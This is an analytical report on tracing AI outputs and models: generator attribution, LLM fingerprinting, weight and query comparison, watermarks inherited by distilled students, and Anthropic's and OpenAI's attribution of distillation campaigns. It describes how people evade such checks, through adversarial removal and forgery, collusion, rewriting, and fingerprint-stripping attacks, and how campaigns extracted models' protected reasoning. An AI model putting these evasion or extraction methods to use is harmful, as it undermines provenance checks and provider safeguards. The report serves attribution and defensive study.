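Image generators leave faint patterns in colour and noise, much as a camera's sensor does. Investigators can look for these patterns even if nobody added a watermark. They collect pictures from several generators, train a classifier to tell the generators apart, and use it to identify the source of a new picture. Published studies often report more than 90% accuracy, but usually in tests where nobody tried to fool the classifier.

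In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested how well 14 such methods could identify which of 12 generators had made a picture of a face. Without an attack, the methods were right between 24% and 98% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Yao and Juarez then altered the pictures too slightly for a person to notice, trying either to hide the real source (removal) or to make the picture point to a particular other generator (forgery).

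The table shows how often the attacks worked on four of the methods. An insider has full access to the detector, while an outsider knows only which generators it covers and trains a substitute to practise on. The resizing column shows the effect of shrinking a picture by a tenth and enlarging it again.

| Trace the method uses | Accuracy without attack | Removal by insider | Removal by outsider | Removal by resizing | Forgery by insider | Forgery by outsider |
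|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98% | 100% | 78% | 49% | 99.6% | 6% |
| Frequency statistics of small blocks | 95% | 100% | 93% | 81% | 99% | 14% |
| Noise that smoothing would remove | 67% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Differences from real photographs in pixel values | 64% | 91% | 2% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

The most accurate methods were often the easiest to attack, and none of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust in every test. Forgery was harder than removal because a forged picture has to match one particular generator, not just any wrong one. Across the methods, an outsider's forgeries succeeded at most 25.5% of the time. But even a 6% chance of forgery matters when an investigator uses a picture to accuse a company.

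The outsider's results may be somewhat too high, because Yao and Juarez tried six settings for each picture and counted a success if any of them worked. A real outsider couldn't check which setting had fooled the hidden detector. But an attack designed for a particular method would probably do better than these general ones. Hiding which generator made a picture also doesn't necessarily make it look real, so a detector might still recognise it as AI-made.

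### Identifying generators from a few examples

A classifier trained on 12 generators can't identify a thirteenth, and new ones appear constantly. *Attribution as Retrieval*, a paper by Wang, Cheng and colleagues at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, treats the task as a search through a small database with up to ten sample pictures from each generator. A program reduces every picture to its finest differences in brightness, where the content is hard to see but the generator's noise remains. It then finds the sample most similar to the picture being traced and attributes that picture to the same generator. To cover a new generator, an investigator adds a few of its pictures and briefly adapts the program.

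With ten examples per source, the program was right 54.0% of the time on GenImage, a collection with eight generators and real photographs, where guessing would score 11.1%. On another collection, WildFake, it reached 62.3%. These results are far better than chance but too weak to justify accusing anyone. The program also wrongly attributed 16.6% of the real photographs in GenImage, about one in six, to a generator.

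Accuracy also varied widely between generators. The program recognised 98.5% of pictures from BigGAN, an older generator of a distinctive type, but only 13.1% of those from Wukong and 23.6% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Several of these generators work in similar ways and leave similar noise. When the program only had to distinguish real photographs, Midjourney and two broad types of generator, it was right 88.7% of the time. Identifying the type could help an investigator narrow a search, but one type may include hundreds of models from different developers. Wang and colleagues also tested the program on blurred and compressed pictures, but not against an adversary who deliberately alters the noise.

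### When the provider is the suspect

Sometimes the aim is to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. A company might pass a safety audit with one model and then switch to a cheaper one. It would have a strong incentive to imitate the audited model's traces, and it could compare the two models to do so. Attestation by a trusted execution environment (TEE) could show which model is running, but only if the provider uses suitable hardware.

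Yao and Juarez (2025), in *AuthPrint*, propose a check for image generators that keeps part of the test secret. During the audit, the auditor picks a few dozen pixel positions at random and tells nobody which they are. The auditor then trains a program to reconstruct the values at those positions from pictures the audited model has made. Because the program has learned that model's particular patterns, it makes larger errors on pictures from another. For a later picture, the auditor computes

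*e* = (1/*l*) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)²

Here *l* is the number of secret positions, *r*ᵢ is the reconstructed value at position *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the real one. If *e* is below an agreed limit, the picture counts as genuine.

Yao and Juarez set the limit so that 95% of genuine pictures would pass. For one generator of faces and cats, no pictures from slightly different versions passed. For Stable Diffusion, fewer than 5% of the pictures from older versions passed when every picture came from the same detailed prompt. With varied prompts, more than 80% passed, so the check is nearly useless for a single picture from a general-purpose service. The check suits services that make one kind of picture, such as profile portraits.

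In the forgery test, the attacker trained a substitute for the hidden detector and used it to adjust pictures from the wrong model. The adjusted pictures passed the checks of two older methods every time, but never passed AuthPrint's. The protection depends on keeping the pixel positions secret and on the provider initially showing the auditor the right model. AuthPrint also missed some cases in which the provider had compressed the model's weights to save money, even though the pictures were visibly worse.

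### Marking duties in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on the market have a transition period. According to Desyatirikov, Anthropic's list of marked models included the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 by 8 November. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

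A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU rule, and about 190 have committed to the code, according to Barnes & Thornburg. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that Anthropic signed as a provider of both models and finished systems. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, so the rule also affects people outside Europe.

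California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider and the system, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty.

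AB 853 also addresses the loss of metadata. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it from uploads. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add such data to what they record.

### Open-weight models

Watermarks like SynthID-Text are part of the program that draws each token, not of the model's weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can use a different program or remove the watermarking step, as users of early Stable Diffusion did with its safety filter. Developers can train a model to produce the watermark by itself, but Gu and colleagues found that such a mark fades when someone fine-tunes the model on ordinary text. (A student model can also pick up a watermark from its teacher's outputs, which helps in recognising copied models.)

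The EU's marking duty includes providers of open-source systems, so a developer can't avoid it by publishing the weights. From 2027, California will also bar websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that leave out the required disclosures. This could make unmarked image generators harder to find, but it doesn't affect text models or copies people already have, and a user can still remove the marking after downloading a generator.

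Unintentional traces remain when a user switches off the watermark, and Yao and Juarez recommend using them when no watermark is available. But the user can alter the pictures before publishing them, and the removal tests suggest that this will often remove the traces. Even a correct match identifies only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded, and no provider has a record of who made the picture.

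## Recognising a leaked or copied model

On 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing AI models. Someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. The model did so well on some tests that users tried to work out who had made it.

The clues pointed to two companies, Mistral and Meta. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the upload page gave the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and some people read "miqu" as "Mistral quantized". In *Arch speculations*, a discussion on Hugging Face, users noticed that the model's size and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, matched those of Meta's Llama 2. One suspected that the model was simply a fine-tuned Llama 2. Others reportedly found its answers very close to those of Mistral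 Medium, one of Mistral's models. The user who examined the tokenizer didn't compare the weights, because the file format made this awkward.

Both theories were partly right. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the company had built the model on Llama 2 for a few early customers. An "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of them had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy.

Mistral may have used the watermark to identify which customer's copy had leaked. Mensch didn't explain what kind of mark it was, or whether the company had used it to find the employee. With only a few customers, Mistral might have been able to trace the leak from ordinary records. Outsiders couldn't check the mark, so they had to rely on Mensch's account.

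### Secret prompts with fixed replies

A developer can mark a model by fine-tuning it to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt. This fingerprint is in the weights, so renaming or reposting the files doesn't remove it. To test a suspicious service, the developer sends the secret prompts like any other customer and checks whether the replies match.

The prompts are hard to choose. No unrelated model will have learned a reply to a string of random characters, but an operator can easily recognise and block such a prompt. An ordinary English question is less conspicuous, but teaching a model random answers to hundreds of ordinary questions makes it worse at everything else. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore use replies that are sensible but uncommon. For each prompt, their program:

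1. ranks the possible next tokens by the probability the model gives them
2. sets aside the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability
3. picks one at random from the next three
4. fine-tunes the model to give that reply.

For the prompt "The best pet for a small flat is a", the first group might contain "cat", "dog" and "fish", and the next three tokens might be "hamster", "rabbit" and "tortoise". If the program picks "tortoise", the marked model will give that answer nearly every time, while other models rarely will.

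Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in a model with 8 billion parameters without significantly reducing its ability. When the fingerprints paired English prompts with random replies, the model became clearly worse after 256. A developer needs many fingerprints because each may work only once. Proving ownership can reveal the prompt, and other operators can then block it.

### A different mark for each licensee

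A developer that licenses its weights to several companies can plant a different fingerprint in each copy, so that a leaked copy identifies the company that received it. Presser's theory about LLaMA relied on a similar identifying mark, a download link in the torrent, which a leaker can delete much more easily than a fingerprint in the model.

Licensees can try to defeat this by comparing their copies' answers. If each fingerprint is in only one copy, they can see where that copy's answer differs from the others and avoid giving the planted reply. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that some fingerprints will be in all the colluding licensees' copies and a comparison won't reveal them.

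The test used 2,048 licensed copies and coalitions of three. Each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given fingerprint, so it carried about 498 of the 2,048 fingerprints. To trace a leak, the developer tries every secret prompt and, for each planted reply that appears, gives a point to every copy that contains that fingerprint. A copy leaked by one company would score about 498, while any other copy would score about 121, the number of fingerprints it shares with the leaked copy.

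Three colluders would have about 29 fingerprints in common (2,048 × 0.243³). Even if they suppressed all the others, each of their copies would score 29, while an innocent licensee's copy would score about seven. With this many fingerprints, the method almost always identified at least one colluder.

Larger coalitions are much harder to trace. For *N* copies, up to *K* colluders and a chance δ of failure, the number of fingerprints that guarantees success grows in proportion to

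2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1) × log(*N*/δ)

A fourth colluder raises this about 25-fold, while doubling the number of licensees adds little. Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small, because sending every question to *K* copies takes *K* times as much computation. But colluders can also average the weights of their copies into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than one copy.

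*BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple per-copy marks don't reliably survive when copies are averaged together. It studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together and each holds a copy. A more elaborate scheme, *ZK-Trace* (2026), correctly traced all 160 single copies and 712 of 720 averages of two copies, and never identified an innocent holder as the source. But each test had only ten holders, and the models recognised pictures or interference with satellite navigation, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

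Tracing also starts only after the leak. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing marks may hold too little information for the codes that trace colluders. It tries to prevent collusion by designing marks so that combining several copies produces a model that doesn't work. A colluder can still leak a single working copy, but that copy carries the colluder's mark.

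### How many matches justify an accusation

Suppose a developer has 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the planted reply to each of them 1% of the time. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least *m* matches is

*P*(*m* or more) = Σⱼ₌ₘ²⁰ C(20, *j*) × 0.01^*j* × 0.99^(20−*j*)

where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* prompts out of 20. The table applies this to a scan of 100,000 unrelated public models. The last column shows how often the test would detect a real copy after heavy alteration, if each fingerprint had a 20% chance of surviving.

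| Matches required | Chance for an unrelated model | Innocent models accused | Altered copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 59 | 1,686 | 93% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 79% |
| 4 | 1 in 23,000 | 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 1 in 730,000 | 0.1 | 37% |

Three matches may be convincing evidence against a single model that a developer already suspects, but a developer who applied the same rule to 100,000 models would wrongly flag about 100. Requiring five matches would avoid almost all of these false accusations but miss nearly two thirds of the altered copies. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Scanning them all would produce about 2,900 false accusations if three matches were required, and about four if five were required.

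More prompts reduce both kinds of error. With 200 prompts, an unrelated model would match two on average and the altered copy would match 40, so a threshold of 15 would separate them almost perfectly.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because models that learned from similar data produce similar outputs. *Holmes* (2025) describes an older ownership test that wrongly identified separately developed image classifiers as stolen, probably because they had learned the same common features. If 1,000 of the 100,000 models resembled the original enough to match each prompt 10% of the time, even the five-match rule would wrongly flag about 43 of them.

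The random choice in step 3 of Nasery and colleagues' method protects against this. However similar another model is, it can't know which of the three candidates the developer picked, so its chance of matching is at most one in three per prompt. For *M* prompts, *m* required matches and *k* candidates, they prove that

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

To guarantee a false-positive rate below one in a million with three candidates, a developer with 20 prompts would need 19 matches. With 1,024 prompts, it would need 426, or 42%. In one test, 77% of 1,024 fingerprints survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, enough to meet that requirement.

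The guarantee covers chance matches, not leaked prompts or errors in the developer's records. *LiteGuard* (2026) recommends treating a match as a reason to investigate further, using new prompts and other kinds of evidence, and asking an outside party to decide if necessary.

### Comparing weights

An investigator who can download both models can compare them even if nobody planted a mark. Two developers who train separately start from different random numbers and normally end up with unrelated weights, even if their models have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A common way to compare two lists of weights, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

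cos(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ*a*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ*b*ᵢ²)

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares matching samples of two models and gives a score of 1 if the samples are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It reads 100–300 megabytes of a file that may be 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. A compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

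The tool can read the compressed file format that deterred the user in the miqu discussion. It might have confirmed that miqu came from Llama 2, whose weights were public, but linking miqu to Mistral would have required the company's private original model.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 public models, using the developers' documents to establish the models' origins. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, and it wrongly linked none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The result is good, but the test was small. Zero errors in 107 pairs is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 2.8%, which would mean up to 2,800 wrong accusations in a scan of 100,000 models. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so the tool does not name a parent when it estimates a probability between 50% and 90%.

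It can also analyse a merge, a model that someone has made by combining the weights of several others. If *y* is a sample of the merged weights and the *x*ᵢ are the same samples from the parents, then

*y* ≈ Σᵢ α*ᵢx*ᵢ

and the tool finds the proportions αᵢ that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the real proportions.

A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how widely certain weights vary from layer to layer. Unrelated models score about 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied copying, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir now publish scores for unrelated models with every result.

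Cisco, the network equipment company, has released a free tool called Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, combines five measurements of the weights into a score from 0 to 1. Tokenizers don't affect its result, because independently trained models often share one. The matching tokenizer in the miqu case was therefore weak evidence.

In Cisco's own test, the tool misclassified four of 111 pairs of models (55 related and 56 unrelated). All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four or completely rebuilding its vocabulary. The tool can also search for a model's likely ancestor among about 150 base models, but it can't find one outside that collection, such as a stolen, unreleased model.

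### Comparing behaviour

If a suspect offers its model only through an API, investigators can't compare weights, but they can send the model questions and check whether its answers are unusually similar to the original's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two models the same random prompts, compares the next token each predicts, and tests whether they agree more often than chance would explain. More than 90% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found about 80% of all related pairs.

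The first figure depends on how many related pairs the test contains. If half the pairs were related, these results would imply that the method wrongly flags about 9% of unrelated pairs. In a search of 1,000 models that included ten real descendants, it would then correctly flag eight of the descendants and wrongly flag about 88 unrelated models. A query test of this accuracy is more useful for checking a particular suspected model than for searching a whole website.

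The descendants that fingerprinting misses may be less valuable to a thief. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) found that most of the descendants its own method missed had lost much of their ability. The missed descendants of one Mistral model no longer behaved like the original and scored about 20% lower on standard tests.

Image generators can be compared in a similar way. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 paper by Ha, Ding and colleagues published by the computing association USENIX, describes a method that sends detailed prompts to a suspect model and a set of known base models. It extracts visual features from the resulting pictures and compares their distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they separate. A statistical test then determines whether the suspect model descends from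 one of the base models or was created separately.

Ha and colleagues report high accuracy on seven widely used generators and many fine-tuned versions, even after someone altered the pictures or slightly changed the weights. *CSF* (2026), a similar method that also needs only queries, gives scores for individual models. Two descendants of the generator Flux each scored 0.857 for Flux and 0.143 for each of the five other candidates. The result for an early member of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family was less clear, with scores of 0.571 for its own family and 0.429 for a later Stable Diffusion model.

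Concern about propaganda prompted some of the interest in such tests. Deepesh Chaudhari founded the ML Model Attribution Challenge, an early contest run by the research organisation MITRE and the AI Threats Working Group. Participants received text from fine-tuned models and had to identify the base models. Chaudhari compares this to nuclear forensics, which traces smuggled material to its origin, and hopes that investigators could one day tell the people behind an influence campaign that they have been found. He acknowledges that tracing AI is harder, as it is much easier to obtain than nuclear technology.

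Similar answers don't prove copying either. *DistDNA* (2026), another query method, warns that a claim of stolen weights or a broken licence needs further evidence, such as documents or a comparison of the weights. Errors are most likely when the true source isn't among the models compared. The accused should also be able to contest the result.

### A teacher's watermark in its student

Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the student model has its own weights. But a student trained on the teacher's watermarked text becomes somewhat more likely to use the words the watermark favours, and researchers call such a watermark radioactive.

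*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains the usual test. The investigator feeds watermarked text to the student and records which token it predicts next at every position. As in the test for watermarked text, the investigator then counts how many predictions are on the watermark's green list and compares the count with what chance would produce. The investigator has to leave out repeated phrases, because the student may be copying a green word from the text it was given.

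An investigator can detect even a very small preference if the sample is large. If half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens 50.5% of the time, 2,000 predictions give a *z* of 0.4, but 1.5 million give 12.2. *TextSeal* (2026) tested a student with 3 billion parameters on between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct tokens. In the best version of the test, the probability of such a strong result by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites probabilities below 10⁻³⁰ even when the investigator's prompts differed from those used to train the student.

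Such numbers rule out chance, but not an innocent explanation. The test detects whether the student model was trained on any watermarked text. A developer that collects ordinary web pages will pick up some text that other people generated with a watermarked model, so investigators also need evidence of deliberate collection, such as account records.

A provider can detect copying with far fewer queries by planting a specific association in its model's responses. Ma and colleagues rewrote a tenth of the teacher model's responses to include a secret trigger and a matching target, then asked the student models trained on those responses about the trigger. The table compares their method with four others on three student models, each in 100 trials.

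| Method | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 94–99% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Secret wave pattern in word probabilities | 1% | 4–8% | 7–16% |
| Green list | 0–39% | 0–88% | 0–1% |
| Inserting a message directly | 27–84% | 52–100% | 0–2% |
| Ma and colleagues' rewriting | 55–100% | 99–100% | 0–2% |

Synonym replacement flagged every student, but only because it flagged nearly every model, including innocent ones. The green list did poorly on two of the three students, probably because 20 answers contain too few tokens to reveal a slight preference for words on the list. Ma and colleagues' method works much better with few queries, but 100 trials are too few to show that its false positive rate is low enough for scanning thousands of models.

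Distillers can weaken an inherited watermark by rewriting the teacher's text before training on it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) measured this with a detection method that needs only the student's answers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method detected 90–100% of students after mild rewriting and at most 33% after stronger rewriting. The watermark often remained in the students' weights. With access to the weights and the exact rewritten text, the researchers detected 87–100% of students trained on text from the middle level of rewriting. A provider will rarely have that text, because the distiller keeps it.

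In *Watermark Basins*, student models trained on rewritten text solved over 77% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 68–69% for those trained on the original text. Ma and colleagues, however, found that paraphrasing made students perform worse and even made the planted association easier to detect. They used a simple paraphrasing program, while *Watermark Basins* used a language model, which may explain the difference.

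Further training also weakens the watermark. In *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text halved the significance of the test result but did not fully remove the traces. A student model can inherit a watermark only if the teacher's text was already watermarked when the student's training data was generated. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, too late to help with the distillation campaigns it had alleged in February.

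### What survives changes to a model

People who download a model often fine-tune it, merge it with another, quantise it or prune it (remove parts of the network to make it smaller). The table shows how well several marks and tests survived such changes. The figures come from *KinGuard* (2026), *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), *FPEdit* (2025) and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026).

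| Change | Mark or test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Chain & Hash, an older set of secret prompts | Erased entirely | *KinGuard* |
| Fine-tuning | Two older planted fingerprints | 0–40% success | *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* |
| Fine-tuning | Watermark in answers on chosen topics | 100% success | *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* |
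| Merging with a mathematics model | Chain & Hash | Rapidly erased | *KinGuard* |
| Merging with a mathematics model | KinGuard | Near 100% success | *KinGuard* |
| Quantisation | FPEdit | Nearly perfect | *FPEdit* |
| Pruning of 5–20% | FPEdit | Over 90% success on average | *FPEdit* |
| Pruning of Llama 2 | Direct comparison of weights | Almost no similarity left | *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* |

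Newer fingerprints survive ordinary changes better than older ones, but each of these studies tested its own method, and independent tests might be less favourable. A developer can't rely on one method for every change. Cosine similarity recognised the quantised Mistral model almost perfectly, but direct comparison of weights failed on a pruned Llama 2.

Deliberate removal is a much harder test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaded eight of ten recent fingerprinting schemes completely and the other two 94% and 65% of the time, while keeping the model useful. FPEdit was among the eight, despite its good results after compression. The attacks worked against developers who can only send queries to a hosted model. If investigators obtain the model file, they can still compare the weights.

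### Copies that stay online

Recognising a copy doesn't remove it from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. OML 1.0, the scheme by Cheng and colleagues, combines fingerprints with financial penalties. The penalties can work against a licensed operator that has put up a deposit, but an anonymous uploader has no deposit to lose.

Mistral apparently didn't try to recall miqu. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove it, and that Mensch had jokingly suggested the uploader "might consider attribution". About a year later, the three compressed versions that miqudev posted in *miqu-1-70b* were still on Hugging Face. By then, other users had converted the model to a format that is easier to modify and built larger models from it. The page for one of these, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*,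 includes an invitation to tip its maker and a joke that nobody should use the model because it contains leaked weights.

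## Identifying the people behind a misuse campaign

Someone who runs a copied model on their own computer can stay anonymous, as miqu's uploader did. People who misuse a model through its provider leave more evidence, because the provider can record every request, the account and network address that sent it, and how the customer paid. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used such records to link distillation campaigns to Chinese AI companies and to link other campaigns to criminals and governments.

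### Linking accounts

A single request rarely reveals much. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might write such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

To find such coordination, a provider clusters accounts that share a payment method, network address, timing or prompt wording. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds two signs: accounts that work around the clock, and sudden changes in the data that identifies a user.

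How much a shared trait proves depends on how rare it is among unrelated customers. The odds that two accounts have the same operator are

odds after = odds before × Πⱼ *P*(trait *j* | same operator) / *P*(trait *j* | unrelated)

Suppose the odds for two accounts start at 1 to 100,000. The table uses invented figures to show how three shared traits would change those odds.

| Shared trait | Chance with the same operator | Chance if unrelated | Odds multiplied by | New odds |
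|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 1 to 200 |
| Network address | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| Timing | 50% | 2% | 25 | 25 to 1 |

The final odds correspond to a probability of 96%, but the calculation assumes that unrelated customers share each trait independently. Customers of the same proxy reseller may share addresses and payment cards without knowing each other, so the cluster may identify only the reseller. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

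Account details can also point to a victim rather than the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, apparently affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who attacked other organisations for about three weeks using a stolen API key that belonged to one of their earlier targets.

Investigators identify the people behind a cluster by comparing the provider's records with outside information, such as staff profiles, registered websites, product launches and other companies' findings. Suspects' mistakes often help. For example, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server address and several access keys for automated Telegram accounts.

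An accusation of distillation can involve three separate conclusions, and the evidence for one may not support the next.

| Conclusion | Useful evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These accounts act together | Shared payments, addresses, timing and prompts | They belong to separate customers of one reseller |
| This organisation runs them | Staff names, company servers, internal work in the requests | An employee acted alone, or someone planted the clues |
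| This organisation trained its model on the answers | Training code, data files, an inherited watermark | It collected the answers but never used them |

Each inference in an accusation adds uncertainty. If an investigator is 99% sure that the accounts act together, 90% sure that a company runs them if they do, and 80% sure that the company trained on the answers if it runs them, the whole accusation has a 71% chance of being right.

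### Anthropic's February accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. It said it had high confidence in all three attributions, which it generally based on network addresses, infrastructure, request metadata (technical information sent with each request) and, in some cases, sightings by other companies.

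| Company | Exchanges | Signs of coordination or copying | Evidence for the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types, and later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
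| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Metadata, infrastructure and a match with the company's public product plans |

Anthropic describes the coordination in most detail for DeepSeek's campaign, which was by far the smallest. A link to named researchers would be good evidence of the company's involvement, but Anthropic didn't publish the metadata or explain what it contained. A name from a company's own login system would be much harder to fake than one a user typed into a form.

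The MiniMax evidence is more useful for showing why the answers were collected. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But AI companies release products so often that a campaign lasting a few weeks could easily coincide with a launch, and a reseller's customers would also want the newest Claude. Anthropic could have made the match more convincing by giving an outside party a dated prediction before the launch.

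OpenAI has provided some support for Anthropic's account. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, but it has its own records, so its account is stronger evidence than a repetition of Anthropic's would be.

### Kimi customers who received Claude's answers

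Anthropic named seven Chinese companies in its September report and gave totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
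| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a provider that looked for unusually busy accounts would have missed them.

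The content of the requests was evidence of where they came from. For example, an engineer who thought he was using Kimi revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. A steady flow of Kimi users' work to Claude would be hard to explain unless Moonshot, or someone who handled its traffic, was involved. An independent tester could check this by sending Kimi questions that contain unique random codes and asking Anthropic whether the codes arrived. Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test.

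Anthropic similarly accused DeepSeek of relaying requests from people using certain programming tools. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude but didn't show them the results.

Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of the relayed exchanges, then reused their encrypted reasoning in new sessions to get Claude to write it out. If the same encrypted reasoning reappears in a later session, someone must have stored it, but that doesn't prove Moonshot trained a model on what Claude wrote out.

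The best evidence of training would come from inside the companies, and Anthropic may have some because the companies' staff also used Claude for engineering. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. A provider can learn much more from reading such requests than from a pattern of suspicious traffic. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors.

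Anthropic didn't publish the code or the transcripts, and these campaigns also came too early for an inherited watermark to settle the accusations. Anthropic's research found that distillation can produce large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes the accusations more plausible, but doesn't show what any of the accused companies did with its data.

Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes the totals less certain. A fixed instruction that Alibaba allegedly added to its requests could help separate them, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic.

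The case against MiniMax relies partly on a weaker inference. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and takes this limited selection as a sign that the service existed to collect training data. But any reseller in China would have a good commercial reason to concentrate on models its customers can't buy directly.

### OpenAI's July campaign

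On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract protected reasoning from its models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI first noticed a small amount of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it found 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that matched the same extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

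Users averaged four requests each over those two days, so clustering again mattered more than any one account's volume. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related, so it did not claim that Moonshot controlled 15,000 accounts.

*OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Tom's Hardware) notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. Without a success rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the campaign produced a useful training set.

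At least one group of independent researchers also tested related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported them to the companies. Some of the earliest activity could have come from such researchers, although a small test wouldn't explain thousands of users later that month.

OpenAI waited before naming anyone. Greg Brockman, its president, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Such a delay is reassuring in an investigator, but outsiders still can't tell what changed between July and September.

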